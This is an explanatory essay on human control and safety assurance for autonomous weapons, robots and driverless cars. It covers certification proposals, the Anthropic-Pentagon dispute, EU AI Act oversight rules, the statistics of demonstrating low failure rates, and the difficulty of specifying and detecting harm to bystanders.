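There is no agreed definition of meaningful human control. It might mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or watching it until impact with the power to abort. People in combat also make deadly mistakes. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Humans were in control throughout, and one investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to react to what they see, and time pressure makes people overlook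 evidence.

Cummings would put human judgment earlier, through two layers of certification. First, senior people certify the legitimacy of a target and the conditions for attacking it. Second, engineers and the military certify that the weapon can identify and engage that kind of target better than a person could in similar circumstances. In Cummings's view, a Tomahawk cruise missile aimed at a mapped building already passes. A weapon that uses a neural network to look for moving targets did not pass in 2019, when such networks could misidentify a bus lying on its side.

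The first layer can fail too. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners working partly from faulty maps had supplied the wrong coordinates. Cummings accepts this but notes that it was at least clear who was accountable. The proposal would also end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Cummings believes armies would be obliged to use a weapon that proved better than people.

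This is a serious alternative, and it answers the argument from responsibility better than campaigners sometimes acknowledge, because it makes manufacturers answerable as well as commanders. It does not answer the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person. It also depends on a test that engineers did not know how to carry out, as Cummings concedes. The test would require measuring how often people make the same mistakes, and there were no international standards for the comparison. An average could also hide a new kind of error, because a flaw in a network can recur across a whole fleet, whereas a pilot's misjudgment affects one attack.

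In a 2025 position paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Cummings later called for a ban on using generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can present false information as fact, and Cummings considers them too unreliable for decisions that could kill civilians or friendly troops. The ban is consistent with Cummings's earlier position, since a weapon that cannot meet the certification standard should not be in use. Models have improved a great deal since the paper, so the argument now rests less on their average accuracy than on whether anyone can put a limit on the errors that remain.

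### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A similar concern about reliability led to a public dispute in early 2026. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. After Hegseth ordered vendors in January to accept any lawful use, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop both limits by 27 February.

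Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement the day before the deadline. He objected that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, so supplying them for that use would endanger troops and civilians. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence. He also wrote that such weapons need proper oversight, which did not yet exist, and that the Pentagon had declined an offer to work together on making them more reliable.

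Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding how the military may operate. Officials argued that existing law and policy set the limits and commanders should not have to ask a company's permission in a crisis.

When the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month.

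An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. But a manufacturer that knows its product is unfit for some use ought to say so, and makers of brakes and aircraft engines routinely state such limits. If the Pentagon did not want the prohibited uses, the limits would have caused it little trouble beyond arguments over borderline cases. Those arguments would have been common because, as Just Security notes, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

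A contract is also a weak safeguard. It binds only one supplier, so the military can turn to another, and a company may be unable to see what classified users do with its model.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Civil law in Europe makes human oversight a design requirement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI for certain listed purposes and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person assigned to this must be able to:

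- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the temptation to trust it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A person who watches the system and can intervene may satisfy Article 14, which does not generally require a human in the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for products.

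The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force adopts an army's system, the exclusion no longer applies. But the Act's list of high-risk police uses covers judgments about people, such as assessing evidence or the risk that somebody will offend. It does not mention physical force, so striking or restraining people does not by itself make a police robot high-risk.

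### Police and private-security machines

San Francisco briefly approved lethal police robots in 2022. A California law passed in 2021 requires police to get their local elected body's approval for a policy on military equipment, which must cover authorised uses, legal rules and training. On 29 November 2022, the city's supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with a robot carrying an explosive when lives were in imminent danger and other options would not work. Only a few senior officers could authorise it. Dallas police had used a robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman in 2016.

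After protests, the supervisors reversed the decision a week later and banned lethal use while a committee considered the matter further. Many residents had objected even though a human would always have controlled the robots remotely. The debate was about when police may kill and who may order it. The process did not require an outside body to test whether the radio link, the firing circuit and the operator's camera view were good enough to avoid killing a bystander.

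Schools have considered less lethal machines. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a plan for Taser-armed drones in schools in June 2022 and paused it within days, as most of its ethics board resigned. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, now offers drones that are stored in boxes inside schools. If an attack begins, remote pilots use the drones' sirens, flashing lights and pepper spray against the gunman and fly the drones into him. Florida has funded trials in three school districts.

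A pilot makes each decision to use force, which satisfies the basic demand for human control, but the physical risk to pupils remains. A 1-kilogram drone flying down a corridor at 15 metres per second would hit a child with about as much energy as if it had fallen from 11 metres.

The FAA mainly regulates outdoor flight, so its rules barely apply to a drone in a school corridor. Federal law forbids arming a drone with a dangerous weapon without the agency's permission, but it is unclear whether that covers pepper spray. Even if it does, permission would allow the flight but would not establish that the weapon is safe to use near children. The school district that buys the service has to judge the safety evidence itself, and much of it comes from the seller.

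There is also a gap in the rules for private patrol robots. California requires human security guards to hold a licence and train in the appropriate use of force, but a patrol robot needs no such licence. In 2016 a 300-pound Knightscope robot collided with a 16-month-old child at a shopping centre in Stanford. The main outside check on these robots is the prospect of a lawsuit after one hurts somebody.

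No US authority certifies police or security machines as safe for using force on people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has helped develop standard tests of how well emergency robots climb, see and handle objects, and a police department can ask for the results before buying a robot. Those tests measure whether the robot can do its job, but not how often it would injure the wrong person.

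## Can a low enough failure rate be demonstrated?

Regulators set numerical limits on how often aircraft, factory robots and drones may fail dangerously, but people disagree about whether anyone can show that a machine meets them. Supporters of mathematical proof would rather not estimate failure rates at all. Aviation engineers estimate them for hardware but accept that testing cannot confirm them for software.

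Suppose a machine fails dangerously at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without such a failure is e^(−rT). A test is convincing if a machine that is too dangerous would rarely get through it. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, testers therefore need a failure-free run long enough to bring that chance down to 1 − C:

hours needed = −ln(1 − C) / r

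At 95 percent confidence, the numerator is about 3. The table applies this to the fleet of 1,000 robots described earlier, which works 4 million hours a year. The last column covers tests designed from the start to allow one failure, which need 4.74/r hours.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours | Fleet time, no failures | Fleet time, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
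| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 9 months | 14 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 7.5 years | 12 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 75 years | 119 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 750 years | 1,200 years |

One failure makes the required test 58 percent longer if the developers don't change the machine. If they fix the fault, they have a new machine, and the cautious course is to start its test from zero.

A machine that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing the run without a failure. For a 95 percent chance, its true rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

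### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Software does not wear out, but its failures still occur at random because its inputs are unpredictable. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

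Developers sometimes hope to demonstrate a low enough failure rate faster by extrapolating from the bugs they have already removed. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

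The last bugs take a long time to find because they rarely cause a failure. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of operation. A fleet of 1,000 machines running around the clock would still trigger each of these faults about once every five years.

Redundant software might make a very low failure rate easier to demonstrate. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours, but testers would only have to measure the one-in-a-million rate of each version.

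Programs written by separate teams can fail together because the teams make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without independence, testers have to measure the joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli also warn that seeing no joint failures in testing doesn't prove independence. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing will most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took that as proof of independence could underestimate the system's failure rate several hundredfold.

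The one exception is a system with few decisions to test, each of which testers can check quickly. If a system made one decision a day and testers could check each in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. Testers can rarely check a weapon's decisions that quickly, even if it makes only a few firing decisions a day, because they would have to replay the long stream of sensor data behind each one.

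Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax the target until they can test it or stop trying to measure it, and they like neither option. Rough estimates can still be useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes the common practice of entering an implausibly low figure for software failure, such as 10⁻³¹, in a fault tree. Suppose the software has a mechanical backup that fails one time in 100, and a separate part of the machine fails one time in 100,000. With the implausible figure, the separate part looks like the weak point. If the software also fails one time in 100, it and its backup fail together one time in 10,000, ten times as often as the separate part, so engineers who relied on the implausible figure would be improving the wrong component.

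### How little a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a related result in 1993. Suppose that before a test an assessor considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failing therefore has only a 50:50 chance of running another t₀ hours without failing. To have a 90 percent chance of running for one year without failing, the robot fleet would first need to have run for nine years without failing.

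These limits concern what engineers can show before a system enters service. Some systems turn out to be far more reliable than anyone could have shown in advance, and Littlewood counts recent airliners among them.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually start with some knowledge of how the developers worked and how similar machines have performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs they can defend, then calculates the result under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs.

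Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a robot's dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour or lower, and needs to be 95 percent sure that it is no higher than 10⁻⁶. Pessimistically, a good robot is only just good, with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁸. A bad one has a rate barely above 10⁻⁶, because that is the bad rate most likely to survive a test. After T hours without a failure:

confidence = 0.9e^(−10⁻⁸T) / (0.9e^(−10⁻⁸T) + 0.1e^(−10⁻⁶T))

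This reaches 95 percent after about 755,000 hours, a quarter of the 3 million in the first table. The saving depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Initial confidence that the rate is 10⁻⁸ or lower | Failure-free hours needed | Fleet time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.97 million | 9 months |
| 80% | 1.57 million | 5 months |
| 90% | 0.76 million | 10 weeks |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor needs no testing, so the claim depends entirely on whatever made them 95 percent sure beforehand. The method makes this obvious, but it does not make a failure rate of one in a billion practical to demonstrate. An assessor who is 90 percent sure of 10⁻¹¹ and wants 95 percent confidence in 10⁻⁹ still needs about 190 years of failure-free fleet operation.

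A failure can reduce confidence much more under this method than in the simple calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In their example, it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. The assessor then needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence if the log records which kind of mistake it was, but about a thousand times fewer if the log records only "a failure".

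The assessor with the less detailed log therefore becomes confident too soon, despite using a method meant to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of mistakes consistent with the log and using the lowest confidence. The missing detail made no difference when there had been no failures.

In an extreme case, the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would almost never make one of the two mistakes. A single mistake of that kind is then such strong evidence of a bad monitor that the guaranteed confidence falls to zero, and no amount of operation without mistakes restores it. To avoid this, the assessor must justify a lowest plausible rate for each kind of mistake, for instance by using the error rates of the best existing systems.

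### What driverless cars have established

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the basic calculation to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

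At the time these figures seemed to rule out a demonstration by driving alone. But Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
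| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one in 35 million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, that is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in the PL d band for the safety functions of factory robots. The two figures measure different things, since Waymo's figure includes crashes regardless of fault and leaves out errors that hurt nobody. Still, few people in 2016 would have expected anyone to demonstrate such a low rate of serious harm in public for a machine that relies heavily on learned software.

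The benefit extends to people outside the car. In September Waymo reported 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 percent fewer involving cyclists. The comparison is Waymo's own, but outside researchers can reproduce it from crash reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator.

There is not yet enough data to establish the death rate. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. At the pace in an earlier Waymo update, just over 4 million miles a week, 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 years, though the fleet is growing. With so few deaths, the rate also depends heavily on which ones are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in which, according to police, another car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting deaths regardless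 of fault would include this one, but counting only those caused by the robotaxi's errors probably would not.

The results also apply only to the roads where the cars drove, which Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped and urban. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and that such incursions had continued despite corrective measures. Nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state that year. Hundreds of millions of miles with good results on city streets had not shown that the cars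 could handle a closed freeway lane. The fact that three cars entered the same closure also suggests that copies of the same software are not fully independent tests.

### New software and new settings

A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how bad the new fault might be. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a repaired safety-critical program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the last change.

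This rule makes it very hard to demonstrate a low failure rate for learned controllers. If developers retrain the robot fleet's network every month, each version runs for about 333,000 hours. Even a month without failures would show only that the rate is below about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, close to the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. A large fleet would have difficulty too. If Waymo released new software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles at 4 million miles a week. Even with no serious-injury crashes, those miles would barely be enough to show a lower rate than human drivers have.

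Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases and uses a separate review to decide whether each new release is safe enough. Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's overall record, but applying the result to next month's software requires trusting the review to catch any change for the worse.

Evidence gathered before a system's operating conditions change can be partly reused afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a car that has driven safely through one winter and will now drive through summer in the same city. In the example, an assessor is 80 percent sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90 percent sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to claim a summer failure rate of at most one in 1,000. After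 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence in that claim is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would.

About eight old scenarios can replace one new one, which usefully reduces the new testing needed. But further winter driving adds almost nothing, because the assessor still doubts whether summer is no worse. A company that moves a robot from a warehouse to a pavement also cannot use this argument, since nobody could claim that the pavement is no harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave cases where the software and the setting both change to future work.

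All these calculations assume that tests resemble use. Suppose testers had run the Patriot 10,000 times for eight hours each, and it had never lost a target. They would have had 95 percent confidence that it would fail less than once per 27,000 hours, but the clock error would still have made the system fail after about 20 hours of continuous running.

Conditions also tend to persist, so a robot may have a long run of easy days. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt that successive decisions are independent, the guaranteed confidence rose at first as decisions without a failure accumulated, but eventually fell. A very long failure-free run could then mean that the robot had stayed in easy conditions.

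### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Nothing dangerous happens in most hours of operation, so testers learn little from them. In a simulator, they can skip those hours. Suppose a child runs in front of a delivery robot in one encounter in 10,000, and the robot hits the child in one of every 1,000 such cases. The robot then hits a child once in 10 million encounters, so testers would have to simulate a billion ordinary encounters to see 100 collisions. If they put a running child in every encounter, they need only 100,000. They then divide the collision rate by 10,000, because running children were 10,000 times as common in the simulation as in real operation.

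This technique is called importance sampling. In general, testers give each simulated failure a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in real use / probability with which the testers chose it

In the cross-entropy method, testers find the scenarios that came closest to failure and sample more like them in the next round.

This saves an enormous amount of testing and makes simulation the only practical way to study many rare events. But the result depends on the figure of one in 10,000. If children run out ten times as often near a school, the robot is ten times as dangerous there. The estimate also leaves out ordinary encounters. If those go wrong once in a million times, they add ten times as much risk as the running children. A simulated child may also be easier for the network to recognise than a real one in a dark coat.

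Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes people make, but a test based on human crashes does not cover mistakes that people rarely make, possibly including some that only driverless cars make.

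Simulation is much better for finding faults and comparing versions than for establishing an absolute failure rate. To trust a simulated failure rate of one in a billion, engineers would have to check the simulator against reality for events that rare, which would take as long as testing the machine itself.

### Task success is a different measurement

Google DeepMind reported in November 2026 that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks.

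These are impressive results for general-purpose models, but neither measures how often a robot fails dangerously. A robot may drop a part without hurting anyone, or pack it perfectly while swinging its elbow through the space where a worker's head was a second earlier. Suppose two robots each attempt 60 tasks an hour and succeed at 96 percent of them, so each fails 2.4 times an hour. If one in a million of the first robot's failures is dangerous, its dangerous failure rate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If one in 100 of the second robot's failures is dangerous, its rate is 0.024 per hour, which is 10,000 times higher.

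The number of trials is also far too small. If testers had watched for dangerous movements in 100 episodes and seen none, they could claim with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3 percent of episodes are dangerous. A useful test would put realistic human figures near the robot, measure every contact and near miss, and report the number of each per hour of exposure.

### What would settle it for each kind of machine

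For small drones over thinly populated land, flight records can show that the failure rate is low enough. In the earlier example, a drone over fewer than 500 people per square kilometre is allowed to crash at most once in 5,000 hours. Showing that it meets this limit takes 15,000 crash-free hours, which 100 drones flying 500 hours a year each would complete in under four months. In the densest band, where the limit is one crash in 500,000 hours, the same fleet would need 30 years without a crash.

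The safety functions of factory robots need failure rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, which service records can demonstrate if manufacturers share data. Ten fleets of 1,000 robots each could demonstrate 10⁻⁷ in nine months, provided nobody changed the safety functions during that time. Manufacturers would have to log every failed stop, including those with nobody nearby, because injury counts would miss most of them.

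**Aircraft and other machines that need 10⁻⁹.** No feasible test of the whole system will do before it enters service. The most promising route is a simple backup that engineers can prove correct or test completely. Ashmore calculates that a modest 32-core computer could try every input to a small program, about 134 million combinations, within a day. Littlewood then suggests combining a measured failure rate for the complex controller with the chance that the simple backup contains any flaw at all:

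chance of system failure = chance the controller fails × chance the backup is flawed

If a controller fails once in 10,000 demands and its backup has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the system fails once in a million demands. This assumes that the controller's failures are unrelated to whether the backup is flawed, which is easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently. It is also feasible to test the controller's failure rate. Engineers put the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor through the roughly 46,000 failure-free demands needed to show one failure in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence. Reaching one system failure in a billion demands would require much more than 99 percent confidence that the backup has no flaws, and it is hard to see how an assessor would get it.

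**Robots among the public.** Companies would have to count encounters with people as well as hours. If 1,000 delivery robots each meet 1,000 people a day, three days without an injury are enough to show a rate below one injury per million encounters. But at one per million, the fleet would injure about one person a day. Showing fewer than one injury a year would take three years without an injury on essentially the same software, which no company is likely to accept. If the robots have a monitor that stays fixed, the evidence for it could remain valid while the controller changes, as long as the new controller does not create situations the monitor has rarely handled.

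Testers can run an autonomous gun turret with the gun disabled and log each time it would have fired. If it observed 300 airliners, birds and friendly drones a day for 100 days and never logged a shot at one, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that it would fire at fewer than one in 10,000 such sightings. Few published figures for autonomous weapons are nearly as informative. The result would no longer apply if the enemy changed its decoys or the army moved the turret somewhere with different traffic.

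## Can harm to bystanders be specified and detected?

Testers can count a turret's mistakes after a trial with a disabled gun, but proofs, monitors and separation rules have to address harm before it happens. They depend on a definition of the harm that is exact enough for a computer to check, and on a sensor that gives enough warning to prevent it.

### Which harms fit in a formula

"Stay 150 metres above terrain" meets both requirements. GPS gives the aircraft's position and altitude, a stored map gives the height of the ground, and the rule is one line:

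altitude − ground height ≥ 150 m

Each term has a known error. If the two errors together could reach 10 metres, the engineer sets the limit at 160.

The law of war forbids striking a person who is surrendering, meaning anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and then neither fights nor tries to escape. People express that intention by raising their hands, dropping a rifle, waving a cloth or shouting, and no formula over pixel values matches all of these and nothing else. A developer could train a network to recognise surrender and write the rule in terms of its output, but a proof that the system follows the rule would be only as useful as the network is accurate.

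"Do not frighten someone off a ladder" is hard for another reason, since the machine never touches the person. Whether a passing drone startles a painter depends on whether the painter heard it coming and how firmly they are standing. Engineers can substitute a measurable rule, such as keeping 10 metres away from anyone on a ladder. That rule forbids a harmless flight past a painter who is watching the drone, but allows a flight at 11 metres that makes a nervous painter fall. It also doesn't protect a person on a stool or a horse unless someone thinks to add those cases.

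Measurable conditions can still stand in for a good deal of ordinary harm. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 hazardous household scenes in a simulator and defined harm in each using simple facts, such as two bodies touching, or a burner being on with a box resting on it. Three people watched 100 recorded episodes, and their majority verdict on whether harm had occurred matched the written condition in 98. However, the simulator supplies exact positions, which a real robot has to estimate from its sensors.

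Developers can now also use a language model to give a robot its rules in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generate and amend such rules automatically. They recall that roboticists who were asked in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into robots objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A rule such as "Do not frighten anyone" is now easy to write down, but only tests can establish whether the model applies it correctly in a given room.

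### Why people are hard to model

Unlike walls, people react to the machine. They may step aside, reach out to touch it, or run. They can also be hard to detect. A parked van can hide a child until the child steps out from behind it, someone crouching to tie a shoe no longer has the outline of a standing adult, and a parent in a group may hide a toddler.

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.7 seconds and 0.45 metres to stop.

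A designer who plans for the worst case assumes that anyone nearby might run at the robot at 4 metres per second, as a child could. A child running at that speed covers 2.8 metres while the robot stops, so the robot may travel at full speed only when nobody is within 3.25 metres. On a pavement where someone walks closely past every three seconds at 1.4 metres per second, each person spends more than four seconds inside that radius, so it is never empty and the robot never reaches full speed. If the robot travels at 0.2 metres per second, the radius shrinks to 1.25 metres, and the robot can move forward about 25 centimetres between one passer-by and the next. At that rate, a delivery one kilometre away would take about three and a half hours.

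A designer who plans for the average case assumes people will carry on with what they are doing. Suppose a child is standing 0.8 metres to one side of the robot's path and 0.4 metres ahead, holding a parent's hand. The robot predicts that the child will stay there and keeps going. Then the child runs after a dropped toy at 2 metres per second and is in front of the robot 0.4 seconds later. The robot has started braking, but it needs 0.45 metres to stop and has only 0.4, so it hits the child at about 0.45 metres per second.

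Designers can compromise by ignoring only very unlikely movements, say those that occur in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. A robot that encounters 1,000 people a day would then meet a movement its designers had ignored about every ten days. Many of these movements would cause no harm, but somebody has to decide whether the rate is acceptable. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for automated cars, lists the kinds of assumption developers should make about other road users but lets developers choose the values.

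Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named the worst-case outcome the "freezing robot problem" in 2010, and argued that robots should expect people to make room. In later trials totalling 488 runs in a university cafeteria, a planner built on that idea did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely, in crowds of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Modelling people's reactions therefore helps a great deal on average, but it helps least with people who will not make room, such as a toddler or someone looking at a phone.

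### How reliably sensors find people

Factories often avoid having to recognise people. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane, usually near shin height, and stops the robot when anything about as wide as a leg enters a set area. An object's presence is easy to specify and measure, so manufacturers can certify the scanner to Performance Level d (PL d). But the scanner cannot distinguish a child from a trolley, and it misses an arm that reaches in above the beam.

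A machine that has to tell people from other objects normally needs a camera and a learned detector. Distance makes the detector's job harder in a predictable way:

height in the image = focal length in pixels × person's height / distance

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at 50 metres. A child 1 metre tall is 20 pixels high at that distance, and might be 12 when crouching. Children are the most likely to do something unexpected, and the detector has far fewer pixels from which to recognise them.

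The best public measurements come from cars. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) used dummies to test four car models that brake automatically for pedestrians. In daylight at 20 miles per hour, the cars hit an adult crossing the road in 60 percent of runs and a child darting from between two parked cars in 89 percent. At night the systems were ineffective. The tests measured the whole system, from camera to brakes, so a hit can result from late braking as well as missed detection. Newer cars do better.

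Clothing still caused problems for pedestrian detection in 2025. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, drove three cars at a dummy in the dark at 25 miles per hour. A Subaru avoided it in all but one run, while a Honda and a Mazda hit it in more than 80 percent of runs. The Honda did not slow down when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. Strips that help human drivers see a person may make that person look unlike the people in a network's training images.

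Accuracy also differs between groups of people. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images and reported that the proportion of people missed was about 20 percent higher for children than for adults. They also found differences between men and women at night. In 2019, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found that detectors were on average about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. These gaps don't show in an overall accuracy figure, and the gap for children matters most for robots in shops and schools.

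Missing a person in one image need not cause an accident, because a camera takes many images a second. If errors were independent, a detector that misses a person in 20 percent of images would miss them in five consecutive images only about one time in 3,000. But errors are rarely independent, because a dark coat that makes a person hard to detect in one image also makes them hard to detect in the next.

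The machine also has to track people from one image to the next. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

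### Unfamiliar conditions

Averages over all conditions are especially misleading for learned detectors. Suppose a network misses one person in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 on rainy nights, and rainy nights make up 5 percent of its encounters. Overall it misses about six people in 10,000, and 84 percent of those misses happen on rainy nights. In a town where rainy nights make up 30 percent of encounters, the same network would miss people about five times as often.

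Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate failure estimate and measure of uncertainty for each situation. For example, two values each for rain, wind and time of day give eight situations. When the machine is unsure whether it is raining, the method divides each new observation among the situations that may apply. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a person detector trained on driving images and found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden.

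The method's drawback is that the number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added. Six conditions with three values each make 729 situations, and each situation needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show a miss rate below one in 1,000. If a situation arises once in 100,000 encounters, collecting those 3,000 takes about 300 million encounters. Like aviation's learning assurance, the method also covers only the conditions that someone listed.

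For anything nobody listed, developers would like the network to report that an input is unlike its training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The simplest approach relies on the network's own confidence, which can be badly wrong. A network choosing between two labels computes a score for each and converts the gap g between them into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

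Far from the training data, the units of a ReLU network stop switching between their two states, so its scores grow roughly in proportion to the input. With two classes, a gap of 2 between their scores gives 88 percent confidence in the higher one. Scaling the input up by five widens the gap to about 10 and raises confidence above 99.99 percent, even though the input is now less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that confidence rises this way in almost every direction away from the data. Pixel values have a maximum, so a camera image cannot be scaled up without limit, but researchers had already made images that look like static to people and that networks label as familiar objects with over 99 percent confidence.

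Better methods compare the network's internal activity with its activity on training examples. They catch many unfamiliar inputs, such as images from a lens covered in mud. But Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general without assumptions about what those inputs will be like. Bystander safety also poses a more basic difficulty. If a network fails to detect a person in a dark coat, it represents the scene as an ordinary dark street, so these methods find nothing unfamiliar.

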